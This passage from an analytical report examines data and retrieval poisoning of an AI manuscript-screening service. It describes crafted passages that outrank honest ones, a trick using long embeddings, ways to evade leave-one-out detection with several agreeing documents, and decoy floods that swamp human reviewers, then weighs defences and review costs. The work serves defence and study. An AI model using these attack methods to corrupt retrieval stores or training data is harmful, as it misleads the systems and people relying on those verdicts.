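| Kumar and colleagues | At most 1 of the 5 retrieved documents | Crafted document outranks the genuine one and misleads the model | 2.9% to 10.1% |
| Apurba and colleagues | 20 to 600 relabelled records | Average F1 across classes | Falls from 0.270 to 0.167 |
| Wang and colleagues | Slanted summaries in the model's input | Change in a score out of 10 | −0.31 to +0.16 |

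Much of the difference probably comes from how many of the retrieved texts were the attacker's. Zou and colleagues sent five crafted texts to a system that retrieved five, and nearly all the texts it retrieved were crafted. When they had the system retrieve more than five, the extra texts were honest ones and the success rate fell. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the system always retrieved at least four other documents along with the crafted one.

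The attacks also differed in how specific their targets were. Zou and colleagues wrote each text for one question and checked that a language model would give the false answer after reading it. Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite genuine documents to contain false statements, but did not optimise them to rank highly, which they say may underestimate the strength of real attacks. The relabelled traffic records did not target any particular case.

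However, a crafted document can sometimes succeed even when honest ones outnumber it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, concentrated on cases with one malicious passage among ten. In some tests, hidden instructions succeeded against their undefended systems more than 90% of the time, while a similar instruction among five traffic records rarely changed a verdict. The tasks, the models and the wording of the instructions all differed, so an operator has to test whether honest documents will outweigh a crafted one in the system in question.

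### Screening what the search returns

Perplexity works well against the oldest kind of attack. Perplexity scores from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, almost perfectly distinguished Zhong and colleagues' crafted word strings from ordinary Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is much less useful against fluent text. Zou and colleagues found that neither perplexity nor rewording the question before the search was enough to stop their attack.

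Zhong and colleagues also found a weakness in how some systems measure similarity. Many multiply two embeddings number by number and add the results. This equals:

length of first embedding × length of second embedding × cosine of the angle between them

A crafted passage can therefore rank highly by having a very long embedding. Suppose the question's embedding has length 1. An honest passage with length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.2, and a crafted one with length 3 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 1.5. If the system treats every length above 1.75 as 1.75, the crafted passage's score drops to about 0.88. With this limit, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and the share of questions for which the search found a correct passage fell from 56.7% to 53.4%.

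This fix removes one trick but doesn't prevent poisoning in general. Cosine similarity ignores vector length completely, and the attack by Zou and colleagues still succeeded 99% of the time when they used it alone. Their texts ranked highly because they were on the right subject.

Keyword search was more resistant to some attacks. Zhong and colleagues got none of their crafted passages into the top 20 results of BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The poisoned documents in RAGuard succeeded against BM25 in 0% to 1.1% of cases, but BM25 was hardly usable there because it found the right document in the top five for only 7% of the questions. Some of the texts by Zou and colleagues repeat the question's words, and such texts would probably rank highly in a keyword search too.

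Operators can also compare the retrieved passages with one another. If several are nearly the same or form a tight cluster, the service can keep one and replace the rest with the passages next most similar to the query. In the example at the start of this section, the language model would then see one crafted passage, with a similarity of 0.91, and four honest ones, at 0.82, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.74.

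A cap of one passage per source has the same effect if all five crafted passages came from one sender, and it doesn't depend on their wording. The attacker would need three senders to supply a majority of the results and five to supply all of them. Because one manuscript yields many passages, the cap has to apply to search results as well as to what enters the store. However, if one laboratory has written most of the useful papers on a subject, the cap would exclude all but one of its passages from the results.

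### Judging each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues propose RobustRAG, a defence that prevents one retrieved passage from influencing how the language model reads the others. The system shows the model each passage separately and combines the answers. For a task with fixed answers, such as choosing a risk class, it takes a majority vote. For open questions, one version counts the keywords across the answers and builds a final answer only from keywords that appear often enough.

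The arithmetic is the same as in partitioned training, except that each vote comes from a passage instead of a separately trained model. If eight of ten passages support a high-risk rating, an attacker must replace three of those eight with crafted passages to bring the vote to 5 to 5.

The system ignores a passage if the model answers that it contains nothing relevant, so not every honest passage counts towards the result. If only three of the ten honest passages are relevant to the manuscript, three crafted ones can produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues state that a reliable answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. A manuscript on a new hazard may have one or two useful predecessors in the store, so it would have very little protection.

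The researchers calculated that the answer was certain to stay correct, whatever one of ten passages contained, for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The figures come from 100 questions per dataset and mostly from small language models. In tests with real attacks, the success rate never exceeded 15%.

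Without an attack, RobustRAG was usually about as accurate as the ordinary system. In one setting, it answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary system. The largest loss on short questions was seven percentage points, and it disappeared when the system judged passages in groups of three. Grouping lets the model combine information from several passages, which may be necessary for judging a manuscript. But ten passages make only four such groups, so one crafted passage then controls a quarter of the votes.

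### Removing one document at a time

RAGuard also uses several calls to the language model, but to find the crafted document instead of outvoting it. The system produces an answer with all five retrieved documents, then one answer with each document left out. It calculates a score for each document:

(1 − s) + 0.5 × d

Here s is the similarity between the two answers, and d is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is removed, or zero if it doesn't fall. Suppose removing one document changes the answer a lot, giving an s of 0.3, and lowers the uncertainty by 0.4. Its score is 0.7 + 0.2, or 0.9. A document whose removal changes almost nothing might score 0.05. The system leaves out the document with the highest score.

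This method resembles RONI, which tests how a training email affects a filter, but runs on every query and needs no labelled test documents. It takes six model calls per query instead of one, though the extra calls can run at the same time. Kumar and colleagues suggest using it only for high-stakes or uncertain cases.

This defence reduced the attack success rate to zero in every test. Kumar and colleagues also retrained the embedding model to rank poisoned documents lower, but that alone reduced the rate only from 10.1% to 7.2% at 10% poisoning. At 5% poisoning, the rate was higher with the retrained model (9.1%) than with the original (6.1%).

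The attacks' true success rate against the defence may be above zero. The defended tests covered only two poisoned shares, 10% and 30%, with one run each. Each of the study's settings had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack. No successes among 33 questions is consistent with a true rate of about 9%, and no successes among 190 with a rate of about 1.6%. The attacks were also weak even without the defence, and Kumar and colleagues had not yet tested it against the attacks in PoisonedRAG.

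Leaving out flagged documents can remove honest ones. At 30% poisoning, the share of questions for which the correct document stayed in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4%. Kumar and colleagues note that the test may flag an honest document because it contains a unique fact that decides the answer. For the screening service, such a document could be the only earlier report of a particular hazard.

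### When most retrieved documents are crafted

The main experiments in RAGuard never had more than one crafted document among the five. Kumar and colleagues warn that two or more documents making the same false claim could escape detection, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

A further problem appears in a simple model where the risk score is the share of retrieved passages labelled high-risk, all the honest passages are labelled high-risk and all the crafted ones are labelled low-risk. The table shows how much the score changes when the service leaves out one passage.

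| Crafted passages among five | Score with all five | Change without one crafted passage | Change without one honest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none left |

With one or two crafted passages, leaving out a crafted one changes the score most, so the test finds it. With three or four, leaving out a genuine passage changes the score most, so the test removes that instead, which helps the attacker. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the test after each removal, but have not published results for this. In the simple model, repeating the test would make things worse once the crafted passages were in the majority.

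The other defences fail in different ways:

| Defence | If most retrieved passages are crafted | How an attacker can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Still catches gibberish | Write fluent text |
| Grouping similar passages | Works better, because the group is larger | Vary the wording and content |
| Cap per source | Prevents it unless the attacker has enough identities | Use more accounts |
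| Comparing labels with class centres | Still works if the centres come from clean data | Write text that lies close to the centre of the false class |
| Separate judgements and a vote | The attacker wins the vote | Send enough documents to outnumber the useful honest ones |
| Leaving out one document | May remove an honest passage | Send several documents that agree |

Voting and leaving out one document work best against a single persuasive passage. Caps and grouping make it harder for an attacker to get several passages into the results. Combining the two kinds of defence therefore makes sense, although none of these studies tested this.

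The service could also reserve some places for its trusted set. If three of the five passages always came from trusted documents, crafted passages could never be in the majority. A vote would then be safe as long as all three trusted passages were relevant and the model judged them correctly. That condition is hardest to meet for new hazards, because the trusted set may contain nothing about them.

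If the service later finds a crafted document, deleting it corrects future searches but not the verdicts it has already influenced. The service should therefore record which passages it retrieved for each manuscript. It can then find the manuscripts affected by the crafted document and score them again without it.

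## What human reviewers can catch

Most of the defences described so far leave some decisions to people. A filter can hold back a manuscript, but someone has to decide whether it may enter the training set or the retrieval store. The screening service can use human judgement at four points.

| Point of review | What a reviewer can find | What a reviewer will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking flagged documents | Honest documents that the filter held back by mistake, and crafted ones with visible faults | Everything the filter let through |
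| Auditing a random sample | Crafted documents that passed the filter, if there are enough of them | Rare ones, and any that look ordinary |
| Confirming labels | Risky documents labelled low-risk, and harmless ones labelled high-risk | Crafted documents with correct labels |
| Approving a retrained model | Changed verdicts on documents in the trusted set | Changes on subjects or triggers that the trusted set lacks |

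Having people confirm labels works best against attacks that depend on a wrong label. In the bank fraud simulation, the detector's misses became its training labels, and a person checking low-risk verdicts could have prevented this. But careful readers often disagree, as the two experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot did on harm severity, so one reader's label on a borderline document is weak protection. A second independent reader would show which labels are in doubt, but would double the cost of review.

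### The queue of flagged documents

Suppose the service receives 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are poisoned. The filter flags 500 submissions, including 60 of the poisoned ones. Only 12% of the flagged submissions are therefore poisoned, and 40 poisoned submissions get through. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 83 hours, or just over two working weeks, to read the flagged submissions.

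The benefit depends on how many of the 60 the reviewer recognises. The table assumes that the reviewer never rejects an honest document.

| Treatment of the 500 flagged documents | Poisoned documents in training | Poisoned share | Honest documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 100 | 1.00% | 0 |
| Discard them all | 40 | 0.42% | 440 |
| Review, recognising all 60 | 40 | 0.40% | 0 |
| Review, recognising 30 | 70 | 0.70% | 0 |
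| Review, recognising 12 | 88 | 0.88% | 0 |

Even a perfect reviewer leaves as many poisoned documents in the training set as automatic discarding does. The 83 hours of review let the service keep the 440 honest documents, which may include the first report of a new hazard. A reviewer who recognises few of the crafted documents returns the rest to the training set with human approval, leaving more poisoned documents there than discarding would.

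The 40 crafted manuscripts that the filter missed may be enough for the attacker. In the SpamBayes example, 40 would raise the rare word's raw score from 0 to 0.66, compared with 0.83 for all 101.

A reviewer who approved every flagged document without reading it would be right 88% of the time, so the service can't judge reviewers by their overall accuracy. It could instead add known crafted documents to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. It would keep these test documents out of training even if reviewers approved them.

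### Auditing a random sample

Only an audit of documents that the filter passed can show what it missed. If a share p of those documents is poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains no poisoned ones is (1 − p)^n. When 1% of documents are poisoned, a sample of 300 contains at least one of them 95% of the time. At 0.025%, the chance is about 7%. That share is 250 poisoned documents in a million, and 250 was enough to plant a backdoor in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained.

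To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one poisoned document, reviewers must read a random sample of roughly 3 divided by the poisoned share. If 0.025% of documents are poisoned, the sample is about 12,000 documents, which would take 2,000 hours to read at 10 minutes each.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document in the sample. If the reviewer recognises a fraction r of them, p in the formula becomes r × p. The table gives the chance of finding at least one poisoned document in a sample of 300.

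| Poisoned share | Reviewer recognises all | Reviewer recognises half | Reviewer recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.42% (40 of the 9,500 unflagged documents) | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.025% | 7% | 4% | Under 1% |

An audit that finds no poisoned documents is only weak reassurance. If a perfect reviewer checks 300 documents and finds none poisoned, the poisoned share could still be as high as about 1%. But finding one poisoned document can be very useful, because the service can then search for similar documents and for others from the same source.

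Unlike with any filter, an attacker can't design a document to avoid the audit's random selection, so the remaining option is to make the document look ordinary to the reviewer.

### Why a careful reader may approve a crafted document

The attack emails against SpamBayes were spam. A person checking their labels would have confirmed every one, and each decision would have been correct.

The same could happen with 101 manuscripts that describe risky experiments and all mention the same harmless laboratory method. Each could be true, well written and correctly labelled high-risk. The damage comes from how often the method appears in high-risk manuscripts, which a reviewer can't see from any single one. A reviewer who reads 50 documents a day from a mixed pile of 10,101 would see one of the 101 about every two days. If several people share the pile, each of them sees even fewer.

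If software sends similar documents to the same reviewer, that person can see the pattern and look for an innocent explanation, such as a new technique that many laboratories have adopted at once.

### Recognising machine-written submissions

Reviewers might also try to spot crafted documents by recognising text written by a language model. Some people are very good at this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to judge whether a human or a machine had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the generated articles or altered them to seem human. People with little such experience did about as well as chance.

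Five readers per document would be expensive. If each took ten minutes, the queue of 500 would need about 417 hours instead of 83.

A more basic difficulty is that many honest submitters use language models too. Outsiders report security flaws to the developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now involved AI to some degree and most were very high quality. Between 15% and 16% of reports identified a confirmed vulnerability, a rate at least as high as in 2024. If curl had rejected everything that looked machine-written, it would have lost most of its useful reports.

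Stenberg recognised the use of AI partly from the wording and partly from duplicate reports whose details matched more closely than he thought possible for human authors. Such duplicates are evidence of shared tools but not necessarily of a shared sender, since two honest researchers who use the same model to examine the same code may send in nearly identical reports.

According to LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg, curl added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters worked poorly because they could open a new account the next day.

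### When submissions outnumber reviewers

Generating a report now takes far less effort than checking one. This imbalance is clearest in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws and, like the screening service, rely on experts to read documents from strangers.

In slides for a talk, Stenberg estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were worthless AI-generated reports, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). After the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, junk reports were no longer a problem. Better AI tools may explain part of this improvement, so it is unclear how much the end of payments contributed.

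The workload did not fall, however. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of previous years. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg wrote afterwards in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Curl's experience suggests that better submissions can also exhaust reviewers, who still have to read them.

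Other programmes restricted submissions or payments:

| Programme | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nextcloud (file-sharing software) | Suspended payments but still accepted reports | Many illegitimate AI-generated reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new reports | An influx of AI-assisted security research |
| Google's open-source programme | Demanded stronger proof in March 2026, and had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports by early October | Invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed reviewers |

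The Nextcloud entry comes from heise online's *Due to AI*, which quotes the company's revised programme rules. *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*, by ph00lt0, reproduces an email in which Nextcloud told researchers that the flood of reports made it hard to identify high-quality ones. SecurityWeek describes the Internet Bug Bounty's pause. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) covers Google's March rules, and Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) covers the later freeze.

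Google's stricter rules evidently did not reduce the load enough. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google has made a similar change to its Android and Chrome programmes and now prefers short reports with a reproducer, which is material that triggers the bug again. A computer can test a reproducer before a person spends time on the report. The screening service has no equivalent, because nobody can test a manuscript's misuse risk by running it.

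None of these accounts describes an attempt to poison a system. Stenberg's slides mention money and reporters who believed they had found a flaw. But an attacker could cause the same overload to get crafted documents past the reviewers.

Suppose the screening service has 83 hours a month to review flagged documents, enough to read all 500 in its queue. The queue includes 60 crafted documents, and the filter has missed another 40. An attacker then submits 1,000 harmless but odd manuscripts, and the filter flags them all, increasing the queue to 1,500. If the reviewers read 500 at random, they see about 20 of the 60 crafted documents. If the service releases unread documents after a deadline, the other 40 also enter the training set. The decoys therefore raise the number of poisoned documents in training from 40 to 80, even if the reviewers recognise every crafted document they read.

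Holding the unread documents indefinitely would keep the crafted ones out of training, but it would also keep out legitimate manuscripts on new hazards. The backlog would grow by 1,000 documents a month for as long as the attacker continued.

### Choosing which reports to read

Once a queue exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the order in which they read it determines which reports have any effect. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an authority that could handle only half the work created by incoming reports of AI risks. An average month brought 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. Each report had a cost in staff effort, a potential damage and an accessibility between 0 and 1, which measured how easily someone could encounter or exploit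 the problem. Its priority was:

log(1 + accessibility × damage)

The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months and used the first three months to set the authority's capacity. The table gives averages for the reports that the authority handled. The last column is damage divided by cost.

| Policy | Potential damage | Cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
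| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority balanced across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Reading reports by priority more than doubled the potential damage handled per unit of effort. Balancing the selection across types of risk lost only about 5% of that, so reviewers can cover neglected subjects without giving up much. These differences are approximate, because a few extreme reports can change an average considerably. For example, the first two policies both ignore damage, yet their averages differ by 13%.

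Cebrian and colleagues then let the authority's choices affect who sends reports. A group becomes less willing to report if the authority handles a smaller share of its reports than it expects. In the simulation, experts became more willing to report and the other two groups less willing. The authority suppressed security and alignment problems, but content moderation and user experience problems, which the simulated experts never reported, came back.

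These outcomes depend heavily on the assumptions. The researchers set the damage scale for expert reports at five times that for ordinary users' reports, and they chose the rule for people's willingness to report rather than basing it on observed behaviour. They also applied the policies to 152,296 toxic conversations with ChatGPT, using toxicity scores to represent damage. That test shows how the policies would order real conversations, but it gives no evidence about whether people stop reporting.

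The simulation also assumes that the authority knows each report's accessibility and damage before reading it. In practice, it would often have to rely on the sender's description. Stenberg said in the talk covered by LWN that reporters labelled every report critical. With the formula above, a report with an accessibility of 0.7 and a true damage of 100 has a priority of 4.3. If the sender claims a damage of 10,000, the priority rises to 8.9, while an honest expert report with an accessibility of 0.3 and a damage of 500 gets only 5.0. The screening service could rank manuscripts by its own risk score, but an earlier attack may have altered that score.

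### How the AI Incident Database reviews reports

The AI Incident Database, which supplies the MIT tracker, has a detailed procedure for human review. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, a source document such as a news article or court filing, from an incident, the editors' own summary of one event.

An editor who receives a report first checks that it describes a specific event, that an AI system contributed to it, and that it caused harm or nearly did. To judge the system's contribution, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The editor then searches existing incidents by names, places, systems and distinctive phrases, and creates a new incident only if the report doesn't match one already recorded. Otherwise, the editor adds the report to the existing incident.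 If the editor can't tell whether the event is new, they keep the report and ask for editorial review.

Under this rule, a hundred articles about one event add a hundred reports but only one incident, which limits how far a large batch of submissions can inflate the incident count. Incidents often attract several reports. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

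Before publishing, the editor compares the title, author, date and text with the original source, and checks that the summary doesn't present allegations as facts. The guide also warns against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it. Editors must open the source behind any quotation, date or link that an AI tool supplies.

Such checks are good at exposing a made-up link or a misquoted article. They are less effective against a false story that someone has published, because the editors record public allegations without independently verifying every claim. The guide's preferred main sources for an incident are court filings, regulators' notices and independent reporting, which makes it harder to get an invented story into the collection. If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors revise or remove the incident.

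Duplicates can also be hard to identify. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of accidents involving the same model of self-driving vehicle often lack any technical detail that would distinguish them. An editor may therefore be unable to tell whether two similar reports describe the same accident, and a crafted report could exploit that uncertainty.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that by December 2022 the AI Incident Database had also built up a backlog of reports about possible future harms that did not qualify as incidents. According to the database, submissions with full details go ahead of bare links. This saves editors work, but a language model can fill in the details as easily as a careful volunteer.

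### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data, and it names data poisoning. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The self-labelling fraud detector has this kind of feedback loop. Article 15 does not mention retrieval stores by name, although it also covers inputs designed to make a model err.

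Human oversight under Article 14 might not reveal poisoning. A person who can override a verdict usually sees one manuscript and one score, and a score altered by poisoning may look plausible.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU product-safety laws. The duties will not cover many risk-assessment systems. The list includes credit scoring and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but its credit-scoring entry exempts financial fraud detection, and it does not mention spam filters or manuscript screening.

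### Dividing the work

People are better suited than software to deciding whether a group of similar documents has an innocent explanation, whether a label is correct and whether a sender is genuine. Comparing the documents is a better job for software, which can search all 10,000 for shared phrases, similar embeddings and common sources. The screening service should therefore give reviewers flagged documents in groups wherever it can, with the senders and arrival dates.

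Suppose the 500 flagged documents form 200 groups, many with a single document, and a reviewer needs an average of 15 minutes per group. Reviewing the queue then takes 50 hours instead of 83. In the 33 hours saved, the reviewer can read 200 documents chosen at random from the 9,500 that the filter passed. If 40 of those 9,500 are poisoned, the sample has a 57% chance of containing at least one. The time per group is a guess, and none of the studies above tested this arrangement.

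Reviewers should use some of the random sample to check low-risk labels, since a wrong one helps an attacker get a risky manuscript through. The service should reserve audit hours in advance so that a flood of flagged documents can't use them up. If the queue still grows too long, the service should keep unread documents out of training, and a limit on how many places one source can occupy would keep a single sender from delaying everyone else's documents.
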